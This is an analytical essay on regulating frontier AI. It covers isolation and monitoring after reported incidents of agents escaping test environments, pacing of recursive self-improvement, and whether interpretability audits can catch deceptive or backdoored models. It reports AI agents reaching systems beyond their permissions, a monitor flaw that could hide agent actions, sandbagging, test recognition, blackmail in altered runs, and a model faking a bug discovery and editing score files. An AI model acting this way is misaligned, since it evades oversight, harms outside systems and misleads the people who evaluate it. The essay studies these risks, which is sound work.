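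The timing of a deployment gate also matters, because the models caused harm during the kind of evaluation that a behavioural gate would require, before any decision about release. A rule that applied only at public release would not have covered that harm. Filan wanted zero-shot analysis to come before a system had any dangerous actuator. For a model that is good at hacking, this would mean securing the test environment before measuring its hacking ability.

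OpenAI's agents also reached government systems. The Russian technology site The Geek reports in *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* that models in internal training and testing gained unintended access to the websites of Australian government agencies. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized and acknowledged that the company had responded badly. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. That figure indicates how widely the agents acted outside their limits, but it doesn't measure the damage they did.

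During the September pause, OpenAI used its own agents to attack its defences. It had already reduced the number of connections between its research systems and the internet, keeping some for purposes such as logging and authentication. According to Business Standard, the agents found weaknesses in almost all of the services that still had these connections. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses. The Tribune reported that the company also said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This is reassuring about casual escapes, but much less so about escapes by a determined and very capable model.

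Monitoring has had weaknesses too. When METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither organization had verified the repairs.

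OpenAI has some evidence that newer models are less likely to try to escape. It built a test based on the July incident, with extremely hard tasks and nearby systems that a model could attack instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Both models ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. However, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra can recognize some tests. Astra may have become more obedient, or it may sometimes have noticed that the targets were there to tempt it. These results matter a great deal if isolation is unreliable, because a company would then depend partly on the model not trying to escape.

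### Better walls and their price

Supporters of the approach can reply that these failures came from poor isolation, not from the idea itself. A model with no working connection to Hugging Face could not have broken into it. The mistakes were in ordinary software, where people can find and correct them by listing every connection, removing those they do not need, and testing the rest with attacks. Nobody can yet examine a large network's goals as methodically.

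The reply is partly convincing, but the September escape happened after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its defences because of the July incident. The company had strong reasons to succeed, and its engineers know their own systems well. Improvements that make models more useful for finding flaws also make them better at finding flaws in the environments that contain them. A test showing that an environment held one model is therefore weak evidence that it will hold the next. A gate based on isolation would need a new test for each substantially more capable model, preferably with attackers at least as skilled as that model.

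Stronger isolation is possible, but it slows research and costs money. OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused great cost and delays to its research. Monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covered. Members of the public kept telling one of OpenAI's security engineers, who was writing anonymously on X, simply to disconnect the models. He explained that training requires access to many different tools and that thousands of researchers build and alter the environments. InfoCom also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would practically require moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He questioned whether the safety benefits would justify this burden for a company that did it alone.

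OpenAI later found a middle option in the choice Adler described, cutting its models off from the open internet during training and giving them stored pages instead. This is much harder to do for customers, because an agent can practise booking a flight on a copy of an airline's website but needs the real site to book one for a traveller. Much of the commercial value of AI agents comes from the connections that make them dangerous, and a company that removes those connections can expect to lose customers to competitors that keep them.

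This pressure makes voluntary limits least reliable for the most useful systems. A common rule could reduce the pressure by applying the same limits to every company, as Aguirre's liability regime would try to do. The rule could require strict isolation during testing and training, when stored copies can replace much of the outside world. In public products, it could allow connections according to the damage each one could do. A developer might have to list the connections, show what happened when skilled attackers tried to get around the limits, and name the person who can cut off each connection.

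The approval would have to cover both a particular model and its connections. If the electricity company's text adviser later received a password to the control system, the original approval would provide almost no information about the new danger. The company would make that change, possibly without telling the developer, so the rule would have to bind customers too. Someone would also have to decide which changes are large enough to need a new review, because businesses add tools and permissions to their software all the time.

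## Limiting the feedback loops AI systems run in

Some researchers and company leaders would restrict the feedback loops AI systems run in, because a list of a system's connections does not show what feedback it receives. An agent with modest permissions can try something, see that it failed and try again a thousand times. A model with no connection to the outside world can still write training code for its successor.

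Control engineers call a system closed-loop if its outputs return as inputs, and open-loop if they don't. A lawn sprinkler on a timer is open-loop because it runs for ten minutes even in the rain. A sprinkler with a moisture sensor is closed-loop because it measures the effect of its watering and stops when the soil is wet enough.

Gordon Seidoh Worley applies the distinction to AI in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*. He argues that an open-loop system may be very good at a task but can't improve itself. A person has to improve it, which gives that person a chance to ask whether the improvement is wise. A closed-loop system can adjust its behavior based on its own results, so people may drop out of the process before they have asked that question. Worley compares a device that launches nuclear missiles automatically with a system in which a person makes the final decision.

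He suggests a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, and especially on using AI systems to improve themselves or train others. He guesses that this would make people perhaps 20 per cent safer, but gives no calculation. He also lists the main objections. No physical system is completely open-loop, and two open-loop systems can form a closed one when somebody joins them. A language model whose parameters never change may still learn from notes it keeps. A closed-loop system might be mistaken for an open-loop one until nobody could control it. People can also close the loop themselves, by improving an open-loop system until it is dangerous.

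One of Worley's readers pointed out that factories have used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars and advanced heating systems work in a similar way. Engineers keep these controllers safe by limiting how far and how fast they may change a setting. A general ban would cover all of these machines, so a workable rule has to specify which loops it covers and how strong each may become.

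### What a rule on each loop would restrict

The shortest loop runs within a task. A coding agent runs a test, reads the error message and changes the code until the test passes. Its parameters stay the same, so it loses what it learned when the task ends unless it keeps notes. A rule could cap the number of steps, erase the notes between tasks, or require a person to restart the agent after some hours. Developers can enforce such limits easily because their own software runs the agent. But agents are useful mostly because of this loop, and a cap on each agent would do little to limit many agents working together, as in the July attack on Hugging Face.

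Other systems learn from use after release, such as a chatbot that a company trains on customers' conversations. Another of Worley's readers described a version in which software splits each answer into factual claims, checks them against trusted sources and trains the next model on the corrected results. He warned that once the system had accepted a false claim, it would reject true texts that contradicted it, and later versions would never be trained on the evidence needed to correct the mistake. A rule could forbid changes to a released model's parameters, or treat every update as a new version that has to pass the gate. An inspector could check compliance by comparing two copies of the parameters without understanding either. Either rule would also delay repairs.

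In reinforcement learning with real tools, a model learns by trial and error on real systems. It attempts tasks, a scoring program rates the results, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, so what it learns stays with it. This includes any trick the scorer rewards. OpenAI Five, by contrast, learned by reinforcement inside a simulated game, where its mistakes could harm nobody. A rule could require simulated tools, which OpenAI now uses for its most capable models, or require developers to examine the model at fixed points before training continues.

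In the AI research loop, AI systems do part of the work of building better AI systems, which then do more of it. This loop is slower because it passes through researchers, code and whole training runs. A rule could restrict which models may work on training, which parts of the work they may do, or how soon a new model may start doing it. Regulators would have to decide what counts as taking part, which is hard. A model that designs a training method clearly takes part, but a model that corrects a typo in the training code also does so in a small way. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls the definition of AI-driven self-improvement an open question for anyone who wants to regulate it.

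### How gains compound

Suppose a better model makes a company's researchers 10 per cent faster. They use the extra speed to improve the next model, which makes them faster again. If each gain returns a fraction g of itself, the total is

10% × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = 10% × 1/(1 − g).

At g = 0.5, the sum is 2, so the original 10 per cent grows to 20 per cent and stops there. At g = 0.9, the sum is 10, and the researchers end up twice as fast as they began. At g = 1, every round adds as much as the one before, and the total has no limit. Small errors in measuring g matter most near g = 1. Increasing g from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total by a quarter, but increasing it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total.

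The formula gives the size of the total gain but not its timing, which depends on how long each cycle takes. If every cycle multiplies some measure of progress by 1.5, a company with two-month cycles completes six in a year and gains 1.5⁶, or about 11-fold. With four-month cycles, it completes three and gains about 3.4-fold. Making a company wait before it uses a new model to build the next one could lengthen the cycle. For a company that starts with two-month cycles, the effect would be as follows.

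| Wait added to each cycle | Cycles in a year | Gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 11-fold |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 7-fold |
| 60 days | 3 | 3.4-fold |
| 90 days | 2.4 | 2.7-fold |

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of waiting. Researchers would keep using the previous model in the meantime, and they might achieve more per cycle if each cycle were longer. Waiting also leaves g unchanged, so it would delay a loop strong enough to run away but not prevent it from doing so.

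*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the point at which such a loop begins to amplify itself. That point depends on how strongly gains feed back compared with how quickly further progress gets harder, and it need not come at any particular level of model ability. A company could therefore pass it before anyone noticed an acceleration, or progress quickly without passing it because its researchers were very productive. In the model, improvements that spread between companies can make the whole industry self-amplifying even when no single company is, which a regulator who checked each company separately could miss.

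### How strong the loop is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate the strength of the research loop from public data. People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to complete automation, so the paper asks a narrower question. Would AI progress keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing? It would if the product of three numbers exceeded 1:

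return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1.

Algorithmic efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given ability. Training a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, now takes about 1/700 of the time it took then.

The first number is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, a rise of about 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a rise of about 9 per cent per point, so seven points would not quite double research effort. The product is then about 0.6. Using that as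 g in the simple formula makes the total gain about 2.4 times the original one.

The 9 per cent is the weakest part of the calculation because it comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend running AI systems for their own research. They think the return has been rising, and in a separate note for METR (2026) two of them wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

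The return could also fall as other things begin to limit research, such as data, human judgement or computing power for experiments. If training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one, cutting that step's computing power to zero would only double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, which stall once the easy step can't be improved much further.

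METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one company's feedback loop from the inside. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Lorica, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. The models were still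 mostly helping Anthropic's researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions.

Many of the other figures in circulation come from the laboratories themselves:

- Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings.
- Anthropic's documents for recent models put its speed-up at no less than 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5, both below a doubling.
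- OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction.
- OpenAI also reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these directly measures the loop. A company can devote far more computing power to AI coding without getting much better research from it. In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, reasoned that if non-coding work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could increase total code output only by a limited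 amount. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that the bottleneck is not strict, but it doesn't show that the extra code was useful.

Tests outside the companies have given less dramatic results, although they used older models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, people had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimized version and up to $10,000 each. The Decoder reported that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. Noah Giansiracusa, a sceptic quoted in Scientific American on Anthropic's claims, expected AI to keep progressing and saw no real cause for concern.

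### Proposals to slow the research loop

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for government support for international work on technical and political methods of controlling the speed of automated AI development, but left open when to use them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI systems above a specified level of capability.

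In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to build their successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could behave. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research.

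His plan would put evaluators inside every leading company, then have companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He noted that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The plan aimed to give developers time to make models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without halting training.

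In November, Amodei added "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement to his principles for legislation. Common Dreams reported that he suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). On the assumptions in the table, a 14-day wait would still allow a sevenfold gain in a year, compared with 11-fold without any wait. But it would give evaluators two weeks to find a serious flaw in a model before the company used it to develop the next one.

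OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A capability limit would address the result of the feedback loop more directly than a waiting period, but it would require measuring how capable a model is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

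OpenAI had also called in September for safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a training run, it would presumably have to cover what the model can already do, which systems it could reach, what it might accidentally learn from the scoring, and who could stop the run. This would put the check before the loop starts, where Filan wanted it. But the model changes during the run, so the initial evidence gets less reliable as training goes on, and the developer would probably need to update the case periodically.

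One argument in Anthropic's February risk report shows how such a document can fail. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the report's case about the dangers of automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. The report had also overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the evidence was not public. METR could find these faults because Anthropic had shared some of the unpublished evidence in other joint work. A rule that required safety cases but gave reviewers no access to such evidence would have let these faults pass.

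### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their training in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties. OpenAI then stopped tool use by its most capable models for 11 days in September and October.

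The companies began these pauses after incidents and ended them after strengthening their defences. The pauses interrupted reinforcement learning with real tools but affected the research loop much less, because researchers could keep using existing models for other work. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about double its earlier pace is for October, after Anthropic's pause.

In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. According to UA.News, Amodei said the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety and security first, and would wait longer if it was dissatisfied in January. He said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance, was transferring more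 than 100 other employees, and began training sensitive models on isolated computer clusters.

This comes closer to pacing, because the company delayed the next turn of the loop before anything had gone wrong. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some of the lost time. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models after their promises in September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it announced the delay. These releases are consistent with what Amodei had promised, but they mean that a six-week delay to one stage of training is weak evidence of how much the whole process slowed.

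### What outsiders can see

An outsider can estimate a company's chip count and its data centres' electricity use, but can't tell from these figures which model wrote the training code or how much it sped up the research. Published benchmark results are also incomplete. METR's figure for Anthropic was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 document because METR included newer models that the company had not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that the rate of progress had hardly changed.

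The wider economy may show no warning signs either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that raise economic output. The research loop needs only the narrow ones. AI systems can easily check their results when they work on making training more efficient, so they could become extremely good at it while most businesses notice little difference.

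METR did get access to Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from its published report. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a reasonable objection to publishing the details, but it doesn't apply to showing them to a regulator who is bound to secrecy.

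Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could feasibly publish, including the growth of their algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power. A regulator with these numbers could follow the trend in g without learning any particular method. The companies would supply the numbers themselves, so somebody would have to audit them.

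Embedded evaluators could do that. Amodei wants them to check whether a company follows the practices it claims, and *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express quotes him as saying this should happen "at the level of nuts and bolts". With access to internal logs, they could see when staff first used a new model on training code and whether the 14 days had passed. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, largely to protect their intellectual property. Evaluation can also be too slow. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, longer than the two-month cycle in the example above. Checking that a company has waited takes much less time than measuring how strong its loop is, so a rule based on waiting would be easier to enforce than one based on g.

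### Where a gate would have to stand

Rules that apply at public release mostly don't cover the research loop, in which developers use their models to build later ones. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI as saying, in its announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex, that its team had used early versions of the model to improve training and to help deploy later versions. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, responding to Amodei's September essay, thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did so would keep its strongest model for its own researchers.

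A release gate would still have some indirect effect. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second, slower loop through money, in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for the computing power to produce better models. A company that can't sell its newest model loses some of that revenue. Competitors would also find it harder to learn from a model they couldn't use, so fewer improvements would spread between companies. But a blocked release could free computing power that would have served customers, and the company might use it for research.

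To limit the feedback loop itself, the gate would have to apply before a company first uses a new model for its own AI research. Amodei's November principles would require a risk assessment before internal use begins, and his speed limit would add a wait. The two would work better together, since a wait without an assessment only postpones the use of a dangerous model. The assessment would have to look for flaws that a model could pass on to later models, for example by writing training data or scoring programs that favour its own tendencies. Two weeks of ordinary testing could not be relied on to find a flaw that the model was trying to hide.

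## Whether interpretability tools can tell a safe model from an unsafe one

An interpretability gate needs a test that rarely passes a dangerous model and rarely fails a safe one. The test's pass mark must also be validated by trying the test on models already known to be safe or dangerous and counting the mistakes. Without this validation, a regulator could choose a pass mark but would not know how reliable a pass was.

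### What a pass would be worth

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. The test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 per cent of the safe ones. These figures are invented, and they make the test more accurate than most auditing exercises have been.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Safe | 855 | 95 | 950 |
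| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

A model that passes has 5 chances in 860 of being dangerous, or about 0.6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent before the test. But 95 of the 140 models that fail are safe, so about two in three blocks are false. The effect of a pass follows a general rule:

odds of danger after a pass = odds before × (share of dangerous models that pass ÷ share of safe models that pass).

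The test passes 10 per cent of dangerous models and 90 per cent of safe ones, so a pass cuts the odds that a model is dangerous ninefold. If experts had put the chance of danger at 50 per cent, a pass would lower it to 10 per cent. The share of false blocks also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, the same test would block more than 100 safe models for each dangerous one it caught. Nobody knows the true proportion, so a regulator could not work out either risk from the test's accuracy alone.

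Developers would probably change a failed model and submit it again. If a dangerous model has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in k tries is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 27 per cent for three tries and 52 per cent for seven. With up to seven tries per model, the regulator would release about 26 of the 50 dangerous models and nearly all the safe ones. The chance that a released model was dangerous would then be about 2.7 per cent, rather than 0.6 per cent.

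Treating the attempts as independent is a rough assumption. An unchanged model might get the same result every time, and a developer who finds and removes the cause of a failure has a safer model to submit. But repeated attempts can also select for models whose flaws the test happens to miss, much like the leakage that worried Amodei. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, suggests that a developer with many excellent and varied tests might repeat the cycle of fixing and retesting thousands of times without undermining the tests much. With only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be enough to undermine them.

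### Searching models for planted flaws

Auditing games of the kind Hubinger discussed can measure false passes. In *AuditBench*, the largest such exercise, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. These included flattering users, opposing AI regulation and secretly favouring a particular country. They varied the training to produce 56 flawed models, and trained all of them not to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

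With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised that to 58 per cent without examining the flawed model's internals, by using another AI model to write many varied texts for the flawed model to continue. Interpretability tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on some of the easier models. They made almost no difference on another group, and often made the agent's performance worse on the hardest. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group. Steering models towards honesty by altering their internal signals reduced success to 22.3 per cent.

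Part of the problem was the investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. Some tools produced useful evidence that it did not request, could not separate from noise, or failed to turn into the right guess. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might get more out of the same tools. The results also can't be used to estimate how often a gate would wrongly block a safe model, because every model in the collection had a flaw and the agent knew it was looking for one, whereas an examiner at a gate would not know whether there was anything to find.

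A smaller exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and its partners did include harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they deliberately performed badly on certain tests, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits. A second team spent 160 person-hours studying the models' answers and examining their internal states with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognize a property such as deception. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three harmless ones. After 80 more hours, with permission to train the models, it got two out of five right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

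The probes did better than methods that looked only at behaviour, and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But the harmless models' odd habits also triggered them, and the team found the readings hard to interpret and trust. Training worked better, with a single correct example of the task restoring full performance in both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was an unreliable way to identify the sandbaggers. This may not matter much for a gate on dangerous abilities, because the examiner could give every model the same brief training and judge it on the result. Hubinger had expected training to expose hidden abilities, though Taylor and colleagues warn that their artificial sandbaggers may be easier to correct than a model that underperforms for its own reasons.

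The exercise involved ten models, counting a practice round, and one investigating team, so it cannot establish an error rate. The first team also trained the flaws directly into the models, which may have made them harder to find than flaws that arise by accident. An earlier game at Anthropic went better. Researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this aim. Anthropic's essay reports that several independent methods, including one based on reading the model's internal components, could reveal important facts that ordinary testing did not readily show. It describes the circumstances as relatively favourable.

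### Information that a model holds but does not use

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 400 short medical cases, of which 144 described a hazard that needed urgent attention. The model flagged 65 of the 144, or 45 per cent. A probe trained on the model's internal signals distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Konrad and colleagues cited the 53-point gap between these two figures as a reason not to make interpretability the universal gate.

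The 53 points are the difference between the probe's AUC, which measures how well it ranks cases, and the share of hazards the model caught, which was 45 per cent. A fair comparison would probably still show a large gap. If the probe's scores follow normal distributions, it would catch about 97 per cent of the hazards at the model's false-alarm rate.

The choice of cases may have helped the probe more. A physician invented half of them, and the other half were real messages from patients. The invented cases included 132 of the 144 hazards, and the real messages included 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that had learned only to tell invented cases from real messages would score about 83 per cent without having learned anything about hazards. The probe was also trained on the physicians' labels, which the model never saw, so its verdicts partly reflect the physicians' knowledge.

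Basu and colleagues tested whether they could use the internal information to correct the model's mistakes. They tried four ways of altering internal signals while a model was answering. The first used a different model, Steerling-8B, which was built around labelled medical concepts.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting labelled concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
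| Adjusting components from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching signals at one layer | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Pushing signals towards those of detected hazards, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the last method did clearly more good than harm, and it left 76 per cent of the errors uncorrected. Adjusting random concepts worked about as well as adjusting the relevant ones. The sparse autoencoder had no effect, although 3,695 of its components were significantly associated with hazards. But this was a weak trial of the technique, because the autoencoder was trained on only about 63,000 pieces of text and was not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 components active at once.

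Konrad and colleagues also cite benchmarks in which prompting and further training beat methods based on sparse autoencoders at steering (deliberately changing a model's behaviour). UK AISI's *Interpretability*, a list of open research problems, also states that no way of intervening in a model's internal signals has yet proved reliable. These results weaken Amodei's plan to diagnose a fault, treat it and scan again, at least if the treatment relies on editing the model's internals. They matter less for a gate, which only has to detect the fault. The clinical study is evidence for examining a model's internals to detect faults, since the probe found hazards that the model's answers missed.

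### Reading words inside Claude

Detection is harder when an examiner does not know what to look for, because current tools show only part of what a model contains. In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or recognizable concepts, in a medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Those figures imply that researchers had mapped about 3 per cent at most, though the estimate is rough, partly because they have no settled definition of a single concept. An examiner who found nothing alarming in that 3 per cent would still know little about the rest of the model.

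Anthropic's researchers took another route in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which contains probably the best interpretability results of 2026 for a safety examiner. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model's internal state is disposing it to say, now or later. For each layer of the network, they calculate

J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer),

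which measures how a small change at that layer would shift the state from which the model chooses its words. They average over a thousand texts, so that the result reflects general tendencies and not one context. Multiplying a model's current state by J and translating the result into vocabulary gives a ranked list of words. The paper compares this set of concepts to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available across the brain. It takes no position on whether models have experiences.

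The researchers applied the lens to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed words such as "leverage" and "threatening", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7 per cent.

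On behavioural evidence alone, no blackmail in 180 runs would suggest a true rate below about 1.7 per cent. The experiment shows that this figure can be misleading when a model recognizes the test. The 7 per cent is not an estimate of the rate in real use either, because suppressing signals may disturb the model in other ways. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, usually because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong.

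The lens also worked on two models with planted flaws. One was a copy of the model with the chocolate habit. On all kinds of questions, including simple arithmetic, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the words at the start of its answers, but never did so for a version without the hidden aim. The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" when somebody asked it for ordinary code. In both cases, however, the researchers knew the flaw and had a clean version for comparison, and an examiner of a new model would have neither advantage.

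The researchers say they are not comfortable claiming that monitoring these words is sufficient. The concepts the lens can read account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal signals. Some lists make no sense to human readers, and the basic lens can name only concepts that have a one-word label in the model's vocabulary.

### Interpretability in release decisions

Several of the same paper's case studies come from audits of Anthropic's commercial models, which give some idea of how interpretability could be used before a release. One, which the Opus 4.5 system card also discusses, concerned fabricated search results about Anthropic. Opus 4.5 ignored the results without saying why, and the lens showed "fake" and "injection" while it was reading them. The researchers inferred that the model had recognized an attempt to manipulate it. (A system card is the document a developer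 publishes about a model's tests and risks.)

Four cases came from the audit that preceded the release of Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a flaw in some software, inserted one itself and presented it as a discovery. In another, it edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system. A careful reader of the transcripts could see these actions. The lens also showed words such as "fake" and "manipulation" at the moments when the model decided to act, which is evidence that it was not simply confused. Knowing whether the model made an honest mistake or deliberately deceived would help a developer choose a remedy, since the two probably need different changes to training.

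No developer appears to have said publicly that an interpretability finding decided whether it released a model. Where the reasons for a decision are known, the model's behaviour has mattered more. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist and interpretability researcher, notes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that people noticed the flattery in the model's behaviour, and that OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody at OpenAI traced the problem to a particular part of the network. Potts wrote that he still had no interpretability success story to point to in safety.

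### The shortage of known examples

A regulator could check a tool's accuracy by trying it on models known to be dangerous. If the tool catches all n of them, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident only that it misses fewer than about 3/n of such models. Supporting a claim that the tool catches 90 per cent would take about 30 dangerous models without a miss, and supporting 99 per cent would take about 300.

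Those models would also have to differ from one another. The 56 models in AuditBench have 14 behaviours between them and come from one parent model. If models with the same behaviour count as a single example, even a tool that found every flaw in the test might miss almost a fifth of dangerous models. To measure false blocks, the regulator would need a similar collection of models known to be safe. Nobody knows which of the most advanced models are safe, which is the reason for wanting a gate.

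Labelling is especially hard for deception, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something, and compare it with milder kinds of deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, without considering what its owner believes. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude.

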